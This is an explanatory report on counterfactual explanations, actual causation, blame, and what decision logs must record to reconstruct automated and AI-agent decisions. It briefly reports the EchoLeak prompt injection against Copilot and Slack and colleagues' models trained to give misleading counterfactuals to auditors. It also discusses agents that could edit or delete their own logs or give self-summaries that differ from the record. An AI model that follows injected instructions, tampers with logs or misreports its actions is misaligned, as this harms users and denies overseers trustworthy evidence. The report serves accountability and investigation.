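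In the first of three case studies, two small open models continued news headlines into stories, and a classifier judged whether each story leaned right politically. For a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, the model OLMo wrote right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "Trump" cut this to 0, but masking the word "to" cut it almost as much, to 1. "To" has no political meaning, so the gap in the sentence may have changed the output more than the missing word did.

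Ten runs are also too few for borderline cases. A prompt that produces right-leaning stories 60% of the time would fall below the threshold of 5 in about 17% of ten-run batches, even if nothing changed.

The pooled results are more convincing. The researchers took the 20 words that appeared most consistently in explanations and found 100 new headlines containing many of them. OLMo's stories leaned right 49.8% of the time for these headlines, compared with 38.3% for random ones. Replacing the words with synonyms cut the figure to 31.4%, which is a better test than the comparison with random headlines because the topics stayed the same.

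The other two studies found smaller effects. In the second, new prompts built from words in the explanations produced toxic output 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from words drawn from the offending prompts in general, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the third, which masked whole sentences, paraphrasing the identified sentences reduced the negative sentiment score from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences reduced it to 0.31.

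If a model leans one way regardless of the prompt, the search will find nothing, which at least suggests that the cause lies in the model. The method also requires many runs. With ten runs per version, masking each word of a ten-word headline takes 110 runs, and a 1,000-word document would take about 10,000 before trying any combinations of words. Goethals and colleagues suggest searching long documents by chapter first, then by section and sentence.

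### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

It takes much less work to ask the language model what would have changed its answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on simple predictions, such as whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million. They ran each model on every possible input, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each answer.

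When asked just for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that reversed their prediction but changed far too much. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 always worked, but for nearly half of the houses it had to make more expensive, it proposed the largest house allowed, with the most rooms and floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to change too little. On an income prediction task, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest working change more than 32% of the time on any task.

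In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to edit film reviews and short pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications would change. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between success and general ability, but they used a stricter test, which compared each answer with the smallest change that would work. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

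Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and closer to what human readers considered important, but they did not reverse the models' predictions more reliably. A sensible-looking counterfactual can therefore be wrong about what would change the model's prediction. Investigators can check by giving the model the edited input in a new conversation that doesn't include its earlier answer. This takes one extra run, or several if the output varies.

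## When does a counterfactual explanation identify the cause of a harm?

The explanation "Without the recent change of address, we would have approved your application" has the same form as a legal claim that something was a but-for cause, a factor without which the harm would not have happened. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) calls the but-for test perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, which covers compensation for harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that a defendant can be liable for harm from an AI system only if they were a but-for cause of it.

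A counterfactual explanation can be correct and still leave out a cause that matters. It also describes how the model behaves, which may be only indirectly connected to the harm in dispute.

### Two sufficient causes

Suppose B, the missed payment in the credit bureau's file, belongs to someone else with a similar name. SHAP gives this record 30 points, but removing it would not change the refusal while A, the missed payment in the lender's own file, remains. By the but-for test, the bureau's error did not cause the refusal. Only C, the applicant's recent move, passes the test on its own.

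If A is a genuine missed payment, this result is defensible, since the lender would have refused the loan anyway. If A is also an error, the bureau can point to A and the lender can point to B, and each can truthfully say that the loan would have been refused even without its own mistake. Neither error is a but-for cause, yet the applicant would have got the loan if both files had been right.

Halpern illustrates the same problem with a forest fire in which an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either alone would have started the fire. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, found that automated methods for tracing accidents among teams of AI agents and robots also fail on this problem. They built a benchmark of simulated incidents, with structures drawn from 42 public records of robot accidents. Methods that delete one command at a time failed when either of two commands was enough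 to cause the accident, because the accident still happened after either was deleted.

### Actual causation

Halpern and Pearl (2001), in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition of "actual cause" that handles such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. The definition needs a model of how the relevant facts affect one another. A set of facts X is then an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

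1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. Some change to X prevents the outcome while a chosen set of other facts, W, stays as it actually was.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

When W is empty and X is a single fact, this is the ordinary but-for test.

In the loan example, the actual causes are C and the pair {A, B}, the same two irreducible sets that the search for counterfactual explanations found. The 2001 version was more permissive and let the investigator suppose that other facts were absent. If A were absent, removing B would reverse the decision, so B would count as a cause by itself, and so would A by the same reasoning. Under either version, the bureau's error is a cause or part of one.

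*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) argues that counterfactual explanations miss double causes because they use but-for reasoning. This is true of an explanation that gives only the closest alternative, but not of a complete list of irreducible sets.

A complete list can still miss the cause in cases of preemption, where one cause produces the outcome before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, although most people would call it the cause.

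The lender's software could have worked in a similar way, checking the lender's own file first and opening the bureau's file only if the first was clean. It would make the same decision as before for every combination of A, B and C, but for our applicant it would never have read B. Removing A would not have changed the refusal, because the software would then have opened the bureau's file and found B. Halpern's definition, however, allows us to remove A while holding fixed the fact that the bureau's file stayed closed. The score then drops to 15 and the lender approves the loan. A is therefore an actual cause, and the bureau's error had no part in the refusal.

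These two versions of the software always produce the same outputs, so changing the inputs can't distinguish them, but the decision log can because it records when the software read each file. Halpern makes the general point that choosing between two rival causes requires a fact that would differ depending on which one was the cause, such as the side from which a bullet entered the victim.

### Responsibility and blame

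Halpern and Hana Chockler also defined a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor makes the difference by itself. C needs no other changes, so its degree is 1. B makes the difference only once A is removed, so its degree is 1/2.

| Factor | SHAP points | But-for cause by itself? | Part of an actual cause? | Degree of responsibility |
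|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lender's file | 30 | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| B: bureau's file | 30 | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| C: change of address | 15 | Yes | Yes | 1 |

These degrees add up to 2, so they can't be shares of the compensation. Du and Chen use the same measure and say that it does not apportion legal liability. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that comparative fault lets American courts divide liability by each party's contribution to the harm, considering both the nature of its conduct and the causal link.

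Blame also depends on what someone knew, or should have known, when they acted. Halpern defines the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility given that knowledge. Suppose nine in ten people whose files receive a stray missed payment have no genuine one. Among applicants who have just moved, the bureau's error would make the difference by itself in nine cases out of ten and share responsibility in the tenth, so the bureau's degree of blame is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The missed payment in the lender's file halves the bureau's responsibility for this refusal but hardly excuses its carelessness. A regulator reviewing how the bureau matches names would be more concerned with that carelessness, while a court considering this applicant's loss would probably start with the refusal.

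Causal analysis can't determine what standard of conduct each party should have met. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts of their incidents fixed and changed only the parties' duties, the finding on who was culpable flipped in 69.8% of cases.

### Choosing among true answers

Fernández-Loría and colleagues list three explanations for one refusal of credit. The system would have approved the application without the loan amount, without the annual income, or without the two features that give the range of the applicant's credit score. All three explanations are correct, but the first suggests that the applicant asked for too much, the second that they earned too little, and the third that they had a poor credit history. A lender that sends only one explanation chooses which of these reasons the applicant sees.

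Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that partial explanations are meant to give applicants back some power but also give lenders a new kind of power. Much of it comes from technical settings that applicants never see. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, while a competitor's data makes it $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same person different explanations. A lender also has to choose the alternative outcome. Approval might mean a loan at a high interest rate, and getting a lower rate could require quite different changes. The lender could pick the rate that suits the applicant or the one that earns the lender the most.

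Someone who uses a standard tool is still choosing a type of counterfactual explanation. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sets out several types and finds that nearly all existing methods produce the same one.

According to Halpern, people outside computer science tend to pick whatever was abnormal as the cause. A forest fire needs oxygen, but nobody blames the oxygen because it is normally present. Something can also be abnormal because it breaks a rule. If a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash and was weaker than the law requires, a court may treat it as a cause of the death. If the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force, the blame falls on the circumstances of the crash.

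By this criterion, a misfiled credit record is a better candidate for the cause than moving house, which is ordinary and breaks no rule. A search for the smallest change selects the move instead. Halpern concedes, however, that judgements of normality give the analyst a lot of freedom, because anyone can dismiss an unwelcome cause by calling the alternative too unusual. Legal and professional standards are a safer guide because they exist before the dispute begins.

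### The model and the world

Wachter and colleagues compare counterfactual explanations to statements about why someone holds a belief, which can be true even if the belief is false. "The system would have approved you at a higher income" can likewise be true even if income has no effect on whether people repay.

When software refuses a loan, rerunning it with different inputs gives direct evidence of what it would have decided, because the software made the decision. The rerun is much weaker evidence about what happened next. If the applicant lost a house after the refusal, rerunning the model does not show whether another lender would have agreed to the loan or whether the seller would have waited.

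It is harder to show that a different model output would have prevented a harm when the model controls a moving machine. An engineer can edit one camera image from a crash and check whether the car's software would have recognised the pedestrian. But if the car had then steered differently, its sensors would have recorded different images from then on. To find out whether the crash would still have happened, the engineer has to rerun the drive as well as the model.

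Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, removed obstacles in a simulator to find which ones caused a crash. A neural network steered a car along a track with four obstacles, using a sensor that measures distances with laser light. In one run the car crashed, and when they removed the second obstacle, it still crashed, but in a different way. The second obstacle was therefore a but-for cause of that particular crash, but not of the car crashing at all. They conclude that the investigator has to define which crashes count as the same, for instance those in which the car hits the same obstacle. They also don't count an obstacle as a cause if the car had not yet detected it.

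Elimelech and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of obstacles that was enough to reproduce each of 32 crashes. Even on tracks with 15 obstacles, the median set had only three. Trying every combination on those tracks took a median of 1,152 simulated drives. A quicker method, which first estimated each obstacle's responsibility, found equally small sets in 399. These sets were enough to produce a crash, but the researchers acknowledge that obstacles whose removal would have prevented it may explain a failure better, and they leave that search for later work. For a real crash, the reliability of either kind of result depends on how closely the simulator matches the actual car and road.

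### Retraining and manipulation

Lenders routinely retrain their models, for example after a recession. Barocas and colleagues point out that explanations could also make retraining necessary, if enough borrowers change their behaviour in response. An applicant who follows the lender's advice might still be refused because the model has changed, though Barocas and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. Wachter and colleagues have suggested that the law treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that anyone who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the lender has retrained the model.

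A dispute about a past refusal concerns only the old model, so the lender needs to have kept it. Suppose the retrained version adds 40 points for each missed-payment record and still adds 15 for a recent move. Our applicant would score 95. Removing the move would leave 80, still above the threshold of 70, while removing either missed payment would leave 55. A lender that ran its explanation on the new version would report that the move made no difference and that the bureau's record did, when the opposite is true of the model that refused the loan.

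A developer can also train a model to produce misleading counterfactuals, as Slack and colleagues showed in 2021. They trained models whose explanations made it look about equally hard for different groups to reverse a refusal. When they changed the input slightly, the counterfactual search found a much easier route for one group. An auditor who saw only the explanations for the unchanged inputs would think that the model treated the groups alike.

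The manipulation exploits search methods that start near the actual case and move step by step towards a different decision. Testing every allowed combination of feature values would avoid the problem but is impossible with hundreds of features. An auditor should therefore at least search from several starting points and use a different method from the developer's.

### The hindsight objection

Some safety researchers, most prominently Sidney Dekker, distrust counterfactual reasoning in accident investigations. Once people know how an accident ended, they can nearly always find something that would have prevented it. The statement "It would not have happened if the operator had been watching the road" describes an event that never took place and does not explain why looking away seemed reasonable at the time. Investigators who rely on such statements also tend to stop at the last person who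 could have intervened, before examining staffing, training or alarm design.

Hindsight distorts judgements of blame the most. Halpern gives the example of a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The treatment caused the death whatever the doctor knew, but the doctor's blame depends on whether they should have known about the risk and checked. After the death, the doctor will think it much more likely that the drug was dangerous, and judging them by that later knowledge makes them seem more to blame. Halpern notes that different legal theories have based blame on what a person knew, should have known, or knew afterwards. An investigator can limit the effect of hindsight by saying which of these standards applies.

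A counterfactual analysis stops at the last actor when the investigator chooses to change only what that actor did. The investigator can also ask what would have happened with a second operator or an earlier alarm, and test the answer in a simulator or by comparing sites that work differently. The lender could rerun a year of applications under a rule that ignores any bureau record with the wrong date of birth. If A is genuine, the rule would not have helped our applicant. But the rerun might show that weak name-matching had caused many other refusals, which nobody would discover by studying this refusal alone.

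Du and Chen tested whether software can identify a failure to act. In 74 simulated accidents, a machine started up and struck a maintenance worker because nobody had issued the halt required before the worker entered. Methods that deleted recorded commands one at a time always attributed the accident to the only party that had acted, although that party had followed the rules. Audita, their own system, considered the case where the halt was issued, and correctly identified whoever should have issued it. In a separate test, they gave language models 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. The models named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

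Audita had an advantage, because the benchmark scores answers by the same definitions of cause and duty that Audita uses. The models were also open models, well behind the best of late 2026. But the maintenance accidents show that a counterfactual test can identify causes other than the last actor if the investigator includes omissions. To do this, the investigator needs a record of who was supposed to do what. In another of Halpern's examples, any of a hospital's 100 doctors could have treated a neglected patient, but only one was assigned to.

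Some organisational causes are still very hard to test, since nobody can rerun a company's history with less commercial pressure. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) doubts that even the detailed investigation of Uber's fatal crash in 2018 can settle whether the cause was poor human oversight, inadequate sensor programming or wider flaws in the AI system. However, the but-for test doesn't require a choice between them, because all three were causes if fixing any one of them alone would have prevented the death.

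### Causes in training

The same question applies to how a model was trained. Many models are trained in stages, such as general pretraining followed by fine-tuning for a particular task, and different companies often carry out different stages. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how a model's behaviour would have differed if one stage had not occurred. The method avoids retraining the model by calculating how each update in that stage affected the final model.

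They checked the estimates by retraining models with a stage left out. For models trained in three stages on photographs of faces, online comments or chest X-rays, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.55 to 0.98. In another test, a model was supposed to recognise blond hair but had partly learned to recognise gender. Leaving out the two stages estimated to be most responsible reduced its reliance on gender.

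This could help show whether a harmful bias came from the original developer or from a company that adapted the model. But the method needs detailed records of the training run, its errors can grow quickly for earlier stages, and no one yet knows whether it works for very large models. Double causes are a problem here too, because if two stages each teach a model the same bias, leaving out either one may change very little.

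### Conditions for good evidence

A counterfactual explanation is good evidence about the cause of an automated decision if it meets four conditions:

- It comes from the same version of the model that made the decision, with the same threshold and the original inputs.
- It states which changes were allowed and what counted as a different outcome, preferably under a rule that the organisation set before the dispute.
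- It includes every irreducible set, so that the organisation can't choose which cause to mention.
- The other side, or an expert acting for it, can run its own tests.

Organisations are likely to resist disclosing every set. Barocas and colleagues warn that enough explanations would reveal the whole model, which many firms regard as a trade secret. A court could deal with this by giving an independent expert access under a duty of confidentiality.

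Finding every set can also be impractical. Woydt and colleagues developed a method that provably lists every actual cause, but they showed it to be practical only for causal models with up to 15 variables. For a larger system, the organisation could disclose how it searched and when it stopped, so that the other side could look for causes it missed.

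## What must a decision log record for a decision to be reconstructed?

A log must preserve the inputs, model version and settings that an investigator needs to rerun a past decision. It must also record relevant events outside the model, such as a rule overriding the score. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time.

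### The fields of a log entry

For an automated decision about a person, a useful entry has at least these fields:

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Inputs as received, with their sources | Did the system have the right facts, and who supplied them? |
| Time of each step | In what order did things happen, and which policy applied? |
| Model and software version | Which system should an investigator rerun? |
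| Settings and threshold | Where was the cut-off that day, and had anyone moved it? |
| Output | What did the model itself contribute? |
| Rules applied afterwards | Did something other than the score settle the case? |
| Human review or override | Did a person look at the case, and what did they see? |
| Action taken | What did the organisation do, and when did it tell the person? |
| Shared identifiers | Which records at other firms belong to the same decision? |

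The log must record the input values the model received, not the values on file today. Suppose a credit bureau wrongly reports a missed payment, the model uses that report, and the bureau corrects its error in April. An investigator who checks the applicant's file in May will find no missed payment and may conclude that the bureau never made a mistake.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) stress in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that a log must record what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from written procedures and specifications. They would also record any manual data entry, what the system showed its users, and what followed the decision. These details matter when an organisation says a person checked the result. A reviewer who saw only "75, decline" had much less chance of noticing the bureau's error than one who saw both credit files.

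Some models can give different results for the same input, so recording the inputs and model version isn't enough to reproduce a result. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue of checks for AI systems, asks developers of such models to store intermediate calculations where reproducibility requires it, or to justify not doing so. Saving the random seed, the number that starts a random number generator, may be enough in some systems, but developers have to test this.

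### A changed threshold

The log entry for the declined loan gave the threshold as 70 and said nothing about its history. A fuller entry might read:

- **Time:** 3 March 2026, 09:14:05
- **Application:** 20871
- **Inputs:** A yes (lender's file, read 09:14:02); B yes (bureau's file, read 09:14:03, bureau enquiry 5530917); C yes (application form)
- **System:** risk score version 3.2, software release 8.1
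- **Threshold:** 70, in force since 2 March 2026, 16:30; previously 80; changed by user KM41 under change request 118
- **Output:** score 75
- **Rules applied after the score:** none
- **Decision:** decline
- **Human review:** none
- **Action:** refusal letter sent automatically at 09:15

The lender had lowered the threshold from 80 to 70 the afternoon before. Our applicant scored 75, so the lender would have approved the same application on the morning of 2 March. The change of threshold was a but-for cause of the refusal.

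An explanation that covers only the input features can't reveal this. The SHAP scores for the prediction are 30, 30 and 15 whatever the threshold is. The counterfactual explanations (removing C, or removing both A and B) are correct for a threshold of 70. But the threshold is not a feature, so a search through the features can't return it. An investigator could easily test a threshold of 80, but would have no reason to without knowing that the lender had used it.

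The entry doesn't show that the lender did anything wrong. The highest possible score in this small model is 75, so with a threshold of 80 the score alone could not have led to a refusal. The change to 70 may have corrected a mistake. If the lender kept change request 118, it should give the reason. If the new threshold was an error, the lender can start to remedy it by searching the log for every applicant who has scored between 70 and 79 since the change.

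### Records from before the decision

Change request 118 belongs to a much larger body of records. Cobbe and colleagues divide automated decision-making into four stages, each with its own records:

| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, buying in products and services |
| Model building | Collecting data, preparing it, training, testing |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences |
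| Investigation | Audit, disclosure |

A decision process is "reviewable" if its records let someone examine both individual decisions and the process as a whole. The idea comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A court reviewing such a decision mostly asks whether the process was proper, and only rarely whether the outcome was right. For example, officials must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can often check this without understanding how the model works, using records of how the developers chose the features and what data went into the decision. If someone argues that a recent change of address is irrelevant to credit, the log shows that the model received it, and the design records should show why the developers included it.

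Cobbe and colleagues want private firms to keep records of the whole decision-making process, but don't ask them to meet the same legal standards as public bodies. They don't prescribe a format, so two lenders could both follow the framework and keep quite different logs.

Kroll's account of the Ariane 5 failure showed how responsibility can disappear among many people. *Outlining Traceability* (2021), also by Kroll, makes a related argument and defines traceability as establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. The log entry for the loan only partly meets this standard. It shows that user KM41 moved the threshold, but not what the lender was trying to achieve or whether anyone had estimated how many applicants the change would affect.

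*Record Sufficiency* (2026) objects that reviewers using Cobbe's framework generally have to combine information recorded at several stages. It argues that one record, made when the organisation issued the decision, should be enough to understand that decision. This would help an ombudsman with a hundred complaints to settle, and would prevent an organisation from selecting convenient documents afterwards. But no single entry can contain the history of the training data. The loan entry is a workable compromise because it includes the facts that decided the case and gives a reference number for the rest.

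Reference numbers are even more useful when records are spread across several firms. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises research on "decision provenance", which traces the data that led to a decision, and the effects that followed, across technical and organisational boundaries. The lender's log shows that B came from the bureau, but only the bureau can find out how someone else's missed payment got into the applicant's file. The bureau can use enquiry number 5530917 to find the exact reply it sent.

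### Logs for AI agents

An agent may take hundreds of steps, and its inputs include whatever it reads along the way. Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and work out what information could test each one. They describe three kinds of cause:

- System factors come from development and design, such as poor training data or a mistake in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model.
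- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

They then list three categories of information, and distinguish what an incident report should contain from what companies should keep in case investigators ask for it:

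| Category | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and other components, including prompts, web pages, reasoning traces and actions, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, public documentation, settings such as the random seed | Details of training and testing, a change log for each version, and secure access to the system for reruns |
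| Tool information | Each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, what it requires for access | What the agent asked the tool to do, what came back, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

User prompts and web pages mainly reveal contextual factors, while logs from the scaffolding, the code that connects a model to its tools, mainly reveal system factors. Reasoning traces and records of actions can help identify all three kinds of factor, although Ezell and colleagues caution that a reasoning trace doesn't always match the reasoning behind an action.

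Public information about EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, omits much of the evidence needed to explain the failure. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. According to Ezell and colleagues, the model may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These failures could need different repairs. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the outputs to tell which occurred. They would also need documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix to judge whether the fix was adequate.

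Changing the system prompt of an agent or chatbot can alter its output, much as changing a threshold can alter a decision. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which the company attributed to a modification of the system prompt. Nothing in the users' questions would have explained these answers, so a log of only the questions and answers would have been of little use. An investigator would have found the cause much faster with a log of each change to the system prompt.

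A log of everything the agent saw can still omit relevant information. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses a web browser and saves a snapshot of each page. If the user or the agent had agreed to a site's data-collection policy in an earlier session, the snapshots might not show that agreement. The developer could obtain this information if it supplied the browser, but otherwise might have to ask the user.

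*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for records that connect the user's request, retrieved data, reasoning, tool calls, checks, human approvals and final actions in a single recoverable chain. It finds that rules for vehicle software already require this kind of traceability, but no equivalent rule covers agents in power systems, robotics and communication networks. It predicts that the first general rule will come only after an incident forces regulators to act.

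### A specification for replaying agents

Reading an agent's log is easier than establishing which of its steps caused the outcome, which may require running the agent again with one step changed. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proposes a specification of what companies would have to record to make this possible. It has four cumulative levels and twelve requirements, R1 to R12:

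| Level | Use of the record | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitor the system in general | Documentation, and logs as detailed as the provider chooses |
| L1 | Recover the steps behind a decision, in order | R1 to R4 |
| L2 | Rerun a step with a different action, keeping the original randomness elsewhere | R5 to R9 |
| L3 | Defend a conclusion about the cause against a hostile challenge | R10 to R12 |

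For L1, each step needs a number, a type (such as a model call or a retrieval), and a reference to the earlier step whose output it used. The log must also contain the inputs and outputs, or a code that can later prove a stored copy is genuine. Mahale thinks most existing monitoring tools already reach this level. The last L1 requirement is more demanding, because a recorded rule with no language model in it must produce the final decision. This suits a lender that applies a threshold, but not an agent that makes the final judgement itself.

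The requirements for L2 are less familiar:

- **R5, repeatable randomness.** Language models usually choose each word partly at random. If changing one step gives every later step different random numbers, an investigator can't separate the effect of the change from luck. Each random number should therefore depend only on the run, the step and the repetition.
- **R6, probabilities.** The log keeps the probabilities from which the model drew its words, or enough information to summarise them.
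- **R7, software and hardware.** The same model with the same settings can produce different text on a different computer or software version, so the log identifies the whole installation.
- **R8, safety of tools.** The documentation states whether a tool is safe to run again. Looking up an exchange rate is harmless, but a replay must not send a payment twice.
- **R9, outside information.** The log keeps whatever a tool read from the outside world, and when, because a web page or account balance may have changed since.

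R5 costs nothing if developers include it in the design, but they can't add it to runs that have already taken place. R6 is the most expensive, and Mahale thinks it is the most likely to be dropped in negotiations. Without it, investigators could still estimate a step's effect, but less precisely.

At L3, companies would keep the logs for as long as they keep the system's technical documentation. Where several companies each hold part of a run, either one would be accountable for the whole record or all would use a common identifier. A provider can't meet that requirement alone. Any analysis of the causes would also have to report how often its method gave no usable answer.

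This is one author's proposal, and no provider has tried to comply with it. Mahale derived the requirements from the mathematics of estimating effects, tested them on small artificial examples, and reasoned about the costs without measuring them. A complete record would let investigators study which step mattered, but would not guarantee a correct answer. The loan model's decisions are much simpler to reconstruct. The model has no randomness and calls no outside tools after reading its three inputs, so an ordinary log entry and a saved copy of the software are enough to rerun it.

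### Flight recorders, cars and robots

The best-known decision logs are the flight data recorders in aircraft. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) gives a short history. The recorders arrived in larger aircraft in 1958, and at first recorded little more than the time, navigation data, and the positions of the controls and the surfaces they moved. Modern ones record more than 1,000 measurements, including the autopilot's settings. Cars have event data recorders. Engineers published a standard for these in 2004 and revised it in 2021.

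Recorders usually have limited space and overwrite their oldest data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) says that a flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours, and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. Overwriting works for crashes because people notice them at once, but it would not work for lending, where an applicant may take months to suspect an error.

Winfield and Jirotka proposed a similar device for robots and autonomous systems in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). It would continuously record what the robot sensed and relevant information about its internal state. The 2022 paper turned the idea into a draft standard for social robots, which are designed to interact with people. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it. Another gives the number of records in the box and the period they cover. The rest contain the operating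 data, with times from both the robot's clock and the recorder's in case they differ.

The draft has a field for recording each decision and its reason, but this field is optional, as are the sensor and motor fields. An ethical black box could therefore comply without recording any decisions. Optional fields make sense because robots vary so much, but a rule that required "a compliant recorder" would guarantee very little. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) recommends ethical black boxes for AI systems generally, and acknowledges that choosing what to record is difficult.

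Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested a recorder in a staged accident. Volunteers played warehouse staff, including "Paul", who wore a powered suit that helps with lifting. Paul scuffled with a colleague, who fell. Later, a box fell on Paul while he was working alone. Two other volunteers, who didn't know the script, interviewed everyone and examined the log from the recorder, which was designed to capture 12 values every second.

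At the time of Paul's accident, every reading dropped to zero, and the investigators correctly concluded that the suit had lost power. They were much less certain whether Paul had pushed his colleague in the scuffle. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms, which suggested that he had not. But a fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the sensors that detect muscle activity, so the investigators could not rule out a push. One staged event is weak evidence about recorders in general, but the fault was unplanned, and it shows that a recorder can miss the readings investigators need. One of their recommendations was an alarm to warn the wearer when those sensors fail.

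### Keeping the log out of the system's reach

In the draft standard, data flows only from the robot to the recorder. The recorder can't affect how the robot behaves, and the robot's control system can't read the log. The researchers admit that this conflicts with their aim of letting a robot use its log to answer a user who asks, "Why did you just do that?" A separate program that reads a copy of the log could give such answers without connecting the recorder back to the robot's controls.

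Keeping the log separate is even more important for an agent that can run commands on a computer. If the log is on the same machine, a mistake that disables the machine can destroy the evidence, and an agent with enough access could edit or delete entries. The software that passes the agent's commands to its tools should therefore write the log and send it to a system for which the agent has no password. Investigators should compare the agent's own summary of what it did with the log, because the summary is closer to a witness statement than to a record.

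Ordinary computer logs provide little protection against false or missing entries. Many systems use syslog, which dates from 1983 and was designed to help administrators find faults. TinyFish's *What the log couldn't hide* points out that, according to the document describing syslog's original protocol, the protocol can't verify who sent a message or keep messages in order, and messages can be lost without notice. A program that can reach the log server could therefore send false entries under another program's name.

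The organisation's staff need similar limits. The person who can change the lender's threshold should not also be able to edit the record of the change.

### Detecting later changes

Append-only storage lets software add entries but not change or delete them. Under this rule, the lender would record the 09:15 refusal letter as a second entry linked to the first. However, whoever runs the storage may be able to get around the rule, so outsiders need some way to detect changes. A hash chain provides one:

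1. A hash function turns the first entry into a short code, called a hash. Changing even one character of the entry gives a completely different hash.
2. The next entry includes the previous entry's hash, and the software then hashes the two together. Each hash therefore depends on everything before it.
3. The organisation regularly gives the latest hash to somebody outside, such as a regulator.

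If a manager later deletes "previously 80" from the loan entry, the entry's hash will no longer match the one recorded in the next entry. The manager could recalculate all the later hashes, but the final one would then differ from the regulator's copy. An entry is protected only once the regulator has a hash that covers it, so a lender that sends one each night could still rewrite that day's log before sending the hash.

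A Merkle tree makes it quicker to check a single entry. The software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash is left. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries, the lender needs to supply the entry and about 20 hashes. An applicant could check their own entry this way without seeing anyone else's.

These methods can expose changes, but they can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. transparency.dev's *Trust your data with a tamper-evident log* calls such a log an "accurate" history, which overstates what it guarantees. If the bureau's reply concerned the wrong person, the chain will preserve the mistake. A hash chain also can't show that the log is complete. It can reveal that someone removed an entry, but not that a manager approved a friend's loan by telephone and never recorded it.

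*Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026), a study of falsified and misleading quality documents in the car industry, finds that fabrication succeeded where a record was the only evidence of an event. It therefore recommends a second source, independent of the record's author, in addition to tamper evidence. In the loan example, the bureau's own log is such a source. If the bureau answered 500 enquiries from the lender on 3 March and the lender's log has only 480 decisions, somebody should explain the other 20. These measures won't stop a determined forger, but they make forgery more difficult and more likely to be discovered. They don't help when every document is correct but the product behaves differently outside the test, which also happened in some of the cases.

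### Costs and resistance

Cobbe and colleagues advise against trying to avoid gaps by recording everything. That can require vast storage, and investigators may struggle to find what matters. Detailed logs also contain personal data that could harm people if it leaked, and that police or intelligence agencies may want. Cobbe and colleagues recommend recording information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people likely to review it, encrypting it where appropriate, and keeping a record of who looks at it.

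Personal data is a problem in an append-only log because an organisation may later have to delete it. One solution is to keep the data in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain. The organisation can then delete the data without breaking the chain. It has to add a long random value to the data before hashing, because otherwise anyone could work out whether a hash stands for "yes" or "no" by hashing both. It should delete that value along with the data.

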